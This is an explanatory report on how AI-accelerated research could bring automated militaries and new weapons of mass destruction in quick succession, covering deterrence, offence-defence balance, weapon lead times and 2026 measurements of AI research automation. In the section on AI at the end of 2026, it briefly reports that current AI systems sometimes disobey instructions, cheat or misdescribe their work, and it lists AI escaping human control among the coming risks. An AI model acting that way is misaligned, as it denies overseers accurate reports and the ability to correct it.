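# Automated militaries and the rapid arrival of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction

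## The claim and the terms it uses

Armed forces build artificial intelligence into drones, missiles and command systems, which then need fewer people to run them. Scientists and engineers also use it in research, which could bring new weapons sooner than they would otherwise have come. This report on automated militaries and AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction covers both uses, and the worry that several dangerous military technologies could arrive within a few years of one another and leave governments too little time to respond.

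The claim of a quick succession comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025. An intelligence explosion is a burst of AI progress driven by AI systems doing the research that makes their successors better. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such systems would speed up most other research too, and that large and hard-to-reverse decisions would then come "in rapid succession". Besides weapons, these decisions concern AI systems that escape human control, dictatorships that no longer depend on human supporters, and the ownership of resources in space.

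### Three claims in one

What they hold about weapons breaks into three parts, and it is possible to accept one without the next.

The amount of research that AI systems can do is growing far faster than the number of human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think a century of technological progress, at the pace of the last hundred years, will more likely than not happen within ten years. This assumes that developers keep scaling up AI and nobody arranges a collective slowdown. To convey the speed, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 passing ten times as fast. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

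Dangerous technologies then arrive close together. MacAskill and Moorhouse name engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny armed drones, nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, and atomically precise manufacturing. The last is a still hypothetical way of building objects by guiding individual molecules into place, and it could be used to make further weapons. Faster research might bunch these technologies together. Suppose one weapon is 20 years away at the present pace and another is 50 years away. If research on both goes ten times faster, they arrive after 2 years and 5 years, and the gap shrinks from 30 years to 3. But if the later weapon depends on slow physical experiments and its research only doubles in speed, it arrives after 25 years and the gap is still 23. The bunching therefore depends on how evenly research speeds up across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to speed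 up most in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

Institutions cannot keep pace with a tenfold acceleration in technology, because people would not deliberate ten times faster and many political bodies work to fixed calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second thought experiment, in which technology advances just as it did after 1925 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A milder mismatch already exists, since the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Weapons diplomacy is no quicker. On 21 November 2026, United Nations talks on weapons that operate with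 little or no human oversight closed with a pledge to develop rules within two years, as The News International reported in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. At a tenfold pace, those two years would bring twenty years' worth of new technology.

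Someone might accept that research will speed up but still expect the weapons to arrive one at a time, because they need factories and test ranges. Someone else might accept that the weapons will arrive close together but expect governments to use the same AI to decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help a lot, but think human brains and institutional timetables would remain the bottleneck. They say rapid progress would raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, and that some of the new technology would protect people. They don't say that rapid progress is worse overall than slow progress.

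### Weapons, and forces made of them

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic weapons, radioactive weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990) quotes the commission's additional clause covering "any weapons developed in the future" with a comparable destructive effect. Arms-control specialists still use the term in much the same way, for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In this sense a nerve-gas shell is a weapon of mass destruction even if it kills only ten people.

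US criminal law defines the term more broadly. *Use of weapons of mass destruction*, a section of the 2012 edition of the U.S. Code, covers poisons, disease organisms, dangerous radiation and any "destructive device", which includes an ordinary bomb. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Prosecutors could therefore charge Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a weapon of mass destruction after pressure-cooker bombs full of sharp metal killed three people and injured more than 200, as the Department of Justice announced in *Suspect in Boston Marathon Attack Charged* (2013). In everyday speech, as The Week pointed out in *Why the Boston Marathon bombs are considered 'weapons of mass destruction'*, the phrase suggests nuclear or chemical arms of the sort Saddam Hussein supposedly had. In December 2025 President Trump extended the term further by signing an order that applied it to illicit fentanyl, an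 opioid drug, as the head of the US drug agency described in the DEA's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025). Only the 1948 definition, with its clause about future weapons, helps much in deciding whether a drone swarm belongs in the category.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the Pentagon's, but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that governments and campaigners do not agree on what the term means. It gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

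Whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the orders it is used under. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Without that requirement, the same drones would be autonomous weapons. US policy does not forbid such weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires two rounds of senior approval for most autonomous weapons. It exempts some from this approval, including supervised systems that intercept incoming fire to defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles.

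An automated military is a force in which machines do most of the fighting, supply, planning and command work that people did before. A force would qualify if drones found the targets, software assigned them to other drones, driverless trucks brought up the ammunition, and a few officers set the aims. Launching autonomous weapons such as Harpys is not enough if an army still relies on people to deliver its fuel and plan its operations. Just Security cites the company Scale AI's term "agentic warfare" for the staff work, in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes a "battlefield singularity", the point at which AI replaces people in much of the military and war moves too fast for them to follow. Armies already use AI to help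 find and choose targets, but no country has an automated military.

### What attack and defence cost

The offence-defence balance is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give an example from biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each recipient. Equal progress in design would therefore favour the attacker. They think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in computer security, where both sides work mostly in software.

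For weapons that a defender shoots down one at a time, a cruder measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it. If a hypothetical drone costs $20,000 and the defender fires two $500,000 interceptors to be sure of hitting it, the ratio is 50. An attacker with a ratio far above one can hope to win by buying more drones until the defender runs out of money or interceptors. But $1 million is worth spending if the drone would otherwise have destroyed a $200 million aircraft, and a rich defender can sustain a high ratio for a long time against a poor attacker. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that building and operating a drone swarm is now much cheaper than protecting against one.

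### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by convincing it that an attack would do it more harm than good. A country that cannot stop any incoming missiles may still deter an attack if it can destroy the attacker's capital. With nuclear weapons, this depends on being able to retaliate after being attacked, because the attacker may target the missiles the victim would use to retaliate. A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys or disables all of them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after an attempted disarming strike. The standard example is a missile submarine that an enemy cannot find.

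This is why the size of an arsenal matters less than it seems to. The retaliation that an attacker has to fear is roughly a product of three numbers,

*R = N × s × p*,

where *N* is the number of warheads the victim owns, *s* the share that survive the first strike, and *p* the share of survivors that get past the attacker's defences. Imagine a state with 1,000 warheads in silos whose positions everyone knows. If 2 per cent survive and half of those get through, the attacker faces 10 explosions. A state with 200 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, of which half survive and nine in ten get through, can answer with 90. The smaller arsenal deters better. The larger one may even invite attack, because a rival who strikes first removes so much with one blow, and because its owner, knowing this, has reason to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing everything.

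The usual explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other during four decades of hostility is that both had survivable forces of this kind, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. Scholars disagree about how much nuclear deterrence contributes to peace, and Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan debated the question at book length. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) refers to nuclear deterrence when discussing future AI capabilities, which might also produce a stable stand-off if using them brought catastrophe.

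AI could lower *s* by improving the search for submarines and mobile launchers, and lower *p* by making missile defence effective, whatever the value of *N*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports both fears, along with the political scientist James Fearon's answer that countermeasures could defeat such efforts.

### Major states, small states and terrorists

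The same technology matters in different ways to different owners. A major state such as the United States or China has the industry for mass production and the scientists to use AI across its whole economy. According to an undated OpenAI paper on international security, broad technological advances have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The paper's example is the marine chronometer, a clock for merchant navigation that also transformed naval war. A major state's chief concern is therefore a rival of its own size. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

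A small state cannot match that, so cheap weapons appeal to it. Large numbers of drones might make it too expensive to invade, but missile defence could hurt it more than any other state. If it has 50 warheads, 40 per cent survive and nine in ten of those get through, it can threaten 18 explosions. A defence that let through only one in twenty of the surviving warheads would reduce that to one.

The threat of retaliation is less effective against a terrorist group or a lone individual, who needs no lasting advantage and has no capital to lose. Missile defence is hardly relevant to such people, but biological weapons might be, since an agent that spreads by itself does not require an army. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a group reckless enough to risk its own members could use an engineered pathogen for blackmail, whereas a government responsible for millions of people could not credibly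 make the threat. Lack of skill and materials, and the difficulty of delivering a weapon, have held terrorists back. The practical question about AI is how much "uplift" it provides, which is researchers' term for how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as web search.

Even a large uplift would not by itself produce an attack, because someone must also want to build the weapon and choose it over easier ones. Bajema and Zarka (2025) stress this distinction between capability and intent in *Revolution or Evolution?*, which draws on a year spent collecting the judgements of weapons specialists for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. They describe AI's effect on the spread of these weapons over the next five to ten years as evolution, not yet revolution. A company at the technological frontier doesn't fit neatly into any of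 the three kinds of actor, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a company might be able to build an automated military of its own.

### AI at the end of 2026

When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, AI systems that did research were mostly a projection. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues, who include staff of the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic, had reported measurements. At Anthropic, the share of approved computer code written by AI systems rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The best systems finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. They also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat, or misdescribe what they have done, and they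 still fail at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI systems will automate projects that take months in mid-2028. All these figures concern research on AI itself, where a machine can test its own ideas quickly. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive physical experiments.

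## Why AI might speed up research tenfold

The forecast of a century's progress in ten years depends on a count of research effort, meaning the total amount of thinking that goes into new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the effort of AI systems into human terms by asking how many researchers, working remotely, it would take to contribute as much. Their argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has five steps:

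1. The research effort of AI systems is growing at least 25-fold a year, while that of human researchers grows about 4 per cent a year.
2. Within two decades, and perhaps well within one, the AI total will match the human total.
3. AI effort will keep growing after that, about ten million-fold over the next ten years even on conservative assumptions.
4. A century's progress in ten years needs only about a 600-fold rise in total effort.
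5. Experiments and equipment will hold research back, but allowing for them raises the requirement only about tenfold more.

The ten years start soon after AI matches human researchers, and the extra research effort could take a few years to produce technology.

### From effort to technology

The 25-fold figure comes from multiplying two trends. AI companies keep adding chips, which raises the computation available for running their models about 2.5-fold a year. The cost of running a model of any given ability also falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. If both trends continue, companies can run 25 times as many AI researchers each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is an underestimate, because the AI researchers would also get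 smarter.

They describe 25-fold growth as 600 times faster than 4 per cent growth, since 2,400 per cent is 600 times 4 per cent. That makes the contrast look larger than it is. At those rates AI effort doubles every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so in doublings the ratio is about 80. (It is a coincidence that a century's progress also needs a 600-fold rise in effort.)

In the conservative case, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs by the time AI matches human researchers. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run models doubles each year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten million-fold in ten years.

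To turn effort into technology, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an equation from growth economics:

*g = α × S^λ ÷ A^β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *g* its yearly growth rate, *S* the research effort and *α* a constant. Economists usually measure *A* by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

The exponent *λ* represents "stepping on toes", which means that researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set *λ* at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent *β* represents "fishing out", which means that researchers find the easy ideas first. With *β* at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve to about a fifth. These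 estimates come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly steady rate.

When research effort grows 4 per cent a year, technology eventually grows 4 × 0.75 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year, which multiplies it about 3.5 times over a century. Fitting that century of progress into a decade requires growth of 12.5 per cent a year. Because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, a tenfold faster pace takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. Easy ideas also run out ten times faster, so effort must then grow 40 per cent a year to hold the pace, or about 29-fold over the decade. By the end of the decade, effort would have to be about 21.5 × 29, or 620, times its starting level.

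This assumes that effort rises 21.5-fold on the first day. If it grows at a steady rate instead, the early years contribute little, and the equation implies that effort must grow about 2,700-fold. That is still thousands of times less than ten million-fold. The margin is so wide that the exact exponents matter less than whether an AI system's effort belongs in *S* at all.

### Whether AI can replace researchers

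MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out in early 2025 that AI systems beat doctoral-level experts on multiple-choice science questions and matched specialists on machine-learning problems that take up to four hours. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. METR, a research organisation that makes these measurements, has since found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models (*METR Time Horizons*).

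AI looks weaker in direct comparison with people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants spend roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work, on each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. Human researchers were cheaper than the models above a certain budget, which ranged from nothing to $3,300 depending on the model. Companies have released stronger models since.

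*An apple picking model for AI R and D*, another online post, relays an explanation from Tom Cunningham of METR. AI agents can do research by themselves but run into diminishing returns, so a laboratory does best to spend on agents first and then on people. Human researchers therefore stay valuable until AI can do every part of the work, and until then AI effort does not simply add to *S*. Output can mislead for a similar reason. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, infers from this only that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

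Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) raise a broader doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) suggests in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* why this gap might last. Much recent progress has come from rewarding AI systems for answers that a program can verify, and ability may level off on tasks where no such check exists. Deciding which weapon is worth developing, or whether a prototype would survive in battle, looks like an open-ended task.

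Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. If so, MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right about discoveries and still overstate how soon people will use them.

### Whether AI that improves AI keeps accelerating

Better AI systems can find better algorithms, which make the next systems better without any extra chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop, and they accept that it could fade. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold gain, progress speeds up briefly and then fades. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software.

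Research across the whole economy falls far short of that. With the exponents above, a lasting doubling of effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 24 per cent. For a self-sustaining loop, good ideas would have to be much easier to find in software. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling effort in software generally more than doubles efficiency, and they give such a loop roughly even odds. AI researchers are similarly divided. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that such feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents typically gave the argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, and answers had barely changed since 2016.

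The conservative case leaves out the loop, so someone who rejects the loop can still accept the tenfold forecast. The loop would change how soon AI matches human researchers and how far it surpasses them.

Rendall and colleagues list *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, among what may be the strongest criticisms of the idea. Thorstad objects that its defenders offer too little evidence for their prediction that extraordinary growth will continue until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single step that cannot go faster can hold back the entire process, and that chips run into physical limits. He adds that ability has tended to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, exponential increases in computing power have produced only a steady rise in rating.

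MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation accounts for the first of these obstacles, the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The chess point is weaker than it looks because it depends on the choice of scale. Ord notes that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, measured by the odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in strength. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, and it applies to the conservative case too.

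Ord himself criticises the claim that self-improvement could send ability towards infinity by some definite date. The usual models treat improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in rounds, because someone has to design and train a new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years. But if no round can take less than a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and ability stays finite however much each round adds.

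Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. An AI system can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth will speed up as machines take over the rounds, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off. The steady period could include a decade of research at ten times the usual pace. A few months of rising growth rates could lead to either a plateau or runaway growth, so nobody can predict the outcome from the early figures.

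Anthropic gave METR access to confidential research, staff and unreleased models for an eleven-week study in 2026. stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's contribution to the research may explain 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR called that share uncertain, and said AI could not yet make essential, fully autonomous contributions to the main stages of training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis most to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

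A second measurement, pretraining loss, looks more dramatic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. On those lines, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

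The loss curve is seven times as steep, but that does not mean research is moving seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The loss also barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although models gained a great deal from later training in that period. Kaplan (2026) adds Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and points out that the measure leaves out this later training.

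Broader measures suggest a smaller change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and no acceleration on the fourth. On those three, the newer "reasoning" models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models.

### Experiments and equipment

Research also needs laboratories, test sites and time. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse split effort into thinking and physical inputs, and give thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending. If physical inputs do not grow, thinking has to grow more to compensate, so they raise the required increase from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If effort grows at a steady rate with no new equipment, the equation gives a requirement of about 80,000-fold, which is still far below ten million.

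But this version assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. A footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell describes a model without that assumption. Researchers first do whatever they can in parallel, until they can do little except wait for experiments that must be run in sequence. In that model the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace. Even without fishing out, ten million times more effort then makes research about 13 times faster by the end of the decade, but only about seven times faster on average over the years in which effort climbs. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this model the case "no longer seems clear".

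The table shows how much ordinary progress would happen in ten years under each version if effort rises steadily to ten million times its starting level.

| Assumption | Years of ordinary progress in one decade |
|---|---|
| Main equation | about 280 |
| Main equation, no growth in equipment | about 170 |
| Logarithmic returns, no fishing out | about 70 |
| Logarithmic returns with fishing out | fewer than 70 |

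MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that AI researchers could re-analyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the remaining experiments. Investors would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories, and robots could eventually run them. These replies are plausible for much of chemistry and materials science, where simulation already works fairly well. They help less when the only convincing test of a technology is to build and use it.

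They also argue that progress only has to speed up on average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could together supply a century's worth even if medicine and high-energy particle physics stood still. This weakens the argument considerably as a forecast about weapons, because a century of average progress that came mostly from software would not bring a century of progress in engines, explosives or manufacturing.

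### Which fields sped up in 2026

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in public records up to August and found the clearest one in finding software security flaws. Researchers disclosed 9 flaws in cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, in all of 2025, and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. Lists of flaws that attackers had exploited grew much more slowly.

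Mathematics had sped up somewhat. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. But the number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no sign that papers on the same server contained more theorems, tables or figures than before.

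The evidence from mathematics became much stronger after METR's survey. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859, was released. In the same month OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier (2026) describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. METR had listed this exponent as a case of no acceleration. Six human improvements after 2010 had lowered it by 0.0024 in total, to about 2.3713, and AI then lowered it by about 0.12, some 50 times as much.

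So a field that had not sped up by August could still do so later. But a mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it. METR notes that fields with a single measurable score tend to be those where results are easy to check, whereas physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work by its quality. Several of the easily checked fields had still not sped up by August, including work on the chess program Stockfish and on software for solving industrial planning problems. METR's data covers physical technologies only through cost curves that end in 2013.

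No comparable public record exists for weapons engineering. Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons. They knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, but added that a rival who had one would keep it secret.

They think AI could speed up research most on problems that need expert knowledge and whose proposed answers are cheap to check. Their examples are designing shaped charges (explosives that focus their force in one direction), breaking codes and detecting undersea vehicles. They estimate that a team of six specialists might cost a million dollars per promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. The agents would therefore be worth using even if very few of their ideas worked.

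AI software could also speed up weapons development through faster simulation. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than conventional methods, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until about 2045. They treat weather modeling as representative of the complex physics simulations behind much modern weaponry. But AI weather models learn from decades of daily observations, and few weapons have comparable test data. Faster simulation would also shorten only part of weapons development. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to an existing nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

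## Which weapons could arrive first

A missile submarine takes about eleven years to build, while a program for breaking into computers may take days to write. Faster research would therefore bring some weapons forward much more than others. Lead time, the time from a workable design to a weapon fielded in useful numbers, consists of finishing the design, testing it, producing the weapon and training people to use it. AI speeds up thinking more easily than building, so weapons whose lead time is mostly thinking will probably arrive first.

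### The atomic bomb as a yardstick

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima 80 months later. For the first 44 months, physicists worked out that a bomb was possible and persuaded governments to pay for one. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and spent the remaining 36 months largely on factories. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, took more than 80 per cent of the money, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

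Testing and training added little time to the development of the first atomic bombs because they overlapped with production. Bomber crews began practising in late 1944, months before a bomb was ready. Engineers tested the plutonium bomb in July 1945 but trusted the simpler uranium bomb without a full test. Production stayed slow, and a year after Hiroshima the United States had only about ten bombs.

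If everything had gone ten times faster, the 80 months would have shrunk to eight. But if AI had sped up only the first 44 months that much, and the factories had still taken as long as they did, the total would have been about 40 months, or half the original. This division between design and production is rough, since Los Alamos was still solving design problems in 1945. The time needed to build an industry similarly limits how quickly any weapon that needs its own could arrive.

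### Comparing the steps

Cyber tools, programs that break into or damage computer systems, have the shortest lead times because attackers can often test them on a copy of the target's software and then produce more by copying a file. They are not weapons of mass destruction under the 1948 definition, but an attacker could use them against hospitals or the networks on which other defences depend. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. The attack did not affect any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*.

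In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some signatories sell security services, so they had a commercial interest in the warning.

Drone autonomy comes next. Factories already make small drones in great numbers, so the main missing part is software that finds and attacks targets without a pilot. Developers can load new versions onto an existing fleet, and the war in Ukraine lets them test constantly against a real enemy. Short battery life limits small drones, and *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) lists denser batteries among the advances that could affect deterrence. Training may be the slowest step. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary interviewed for the paper,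 thought AI's effect on armed forces would depend mostly on how well they absorb it.

Known chemical and biological agents need no new design. Germany could use chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, within months of the first proposals, because its chemical industry already made the gas. AI matters for such agents mainly because it could let more people make and use them. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues saw no sign that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a whole society, though they thought this might be true only of the technology at the time.

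New biological agents would probably take longer, despite striking progress in parts of the design work. Generous and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, reached an accuracy that researchers would not have achieved until the 2070s at their earlier pace. But a protein's shape reveals little about how an organism would behave in a body or a population, and experiments on living things are slow. An agent that spreads by itself needs little production, so testing probably takes up most of its lead time. Mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the usual molecules, are even further away.

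Missile defences that could stop a major attack are slow to design, test and build. President Reagan set that goal in 1983 and the United States still cannot meet it. Designers have to allow for decoys whose details the enemy keeps secret, so even a successful test leaves doubt about whether the defence would work in a real attack. A defence against a large arsenal also has to be nearly complete before it protects much, whereas a hundred autonomous drones are useful to an army straight away.

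AI could help find materials for interceptors and their sensors. Generous and colleagues point out that a Google DeepMind AI project identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. These were computer predictions, and laboratories had independently made only 736 of the compounds when DeepMind published its results in 2023.

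Building larger nuclear arsenals requires no new invention. Nine states already have warheads, and political will and the supply of plutonium and enriched uranium limit how many more they can build. Independent estimates put China's arsenal at about 300 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025. Doubling an arsenal takes years, and multiplying it a hundredfold would require a much larger industry.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

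Nobody yet has a workable design for atomically precise manufacturing. The idea, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s, is to build machines that guide molecules into place. In principle, they could assemble almost any stable structure, from medicines to computer chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that at least some versions are possible because living cells contain one, in which molecular machines read genetic instructions and build proteins to match. Biologists might develop the technology step by step by learning to re-engineer those machines.

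The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, and so would be too thick to place single atoms and would stick to them. Drexler replied that the machines would not need fingers because they would position reactive molecules, as enzymes do. Cells do build molecules this way, which supports Drexler's reply. But they work in water with a limited set of ingredients, and the claim that a general-purpose molecular factory is possible goes much further. The fear of "grey goo", machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything, is even more speculative, and Drexler later regretted coining the phrase.

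### A likely order

The table gives a likely order, from soonest to latest. Its entries are rough judgements and not measurements.

| Technology | Design | Testing | Production | Training | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | Hours to months | Fast, on copies | Copying a file | Little | Already here |
| Drone autonomy | Months | Fast, in current wars | Large factories exist | Months to years | Under way |
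| Known chemical and biological agents, in more hands | None | Dangerous and hard to hide | Needs materials and skill | Specialist | Possible now, extent disputed |
| New biological agents | Faster with AI | Slow | Small if the agent spreads | Specialist | Speculative |
| Defence against a major missile attack | Partly known | Slow and inconclusive | Very large | Years | A decade or more |
| Nuclear arsenals many times larger | None | Little | Very large | Years | After an industrial boom |
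| Atomically precise manufacturing | None that works | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Highly speculative |

The first two weapons will probably keep their places in this order, because armies and criminals already use early versions of them. New biological agents would arrive sooner if robots ran laboratory experiments day and night, as would missile defence if simulations became good enough to replace flight tests. Drones could arrive later if jamming or cheap interceptors improved faster than drone software.

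Shelved weapons could also be among the first to arrive. Generous and colleagues mention that the United States has developed a broad range of weapon options that it chose not to deploy. The design work for these is largely done, and rivals may have similar designs on file.

### Factories that build factories

An industrial explosion is a rapid and lasting acceleration in industrial growth that could follow once AI and robots replace most human labour in industry. Today every new factory needs workers, so the supply of workers eventually limits growth. If robots could mine the ore, make the parts, assemble more robots and build the next factory, output could keep doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months, judging by how fast people now build factories and robots. Doubling once a year would multiply output about a thousandfold in a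 decade.

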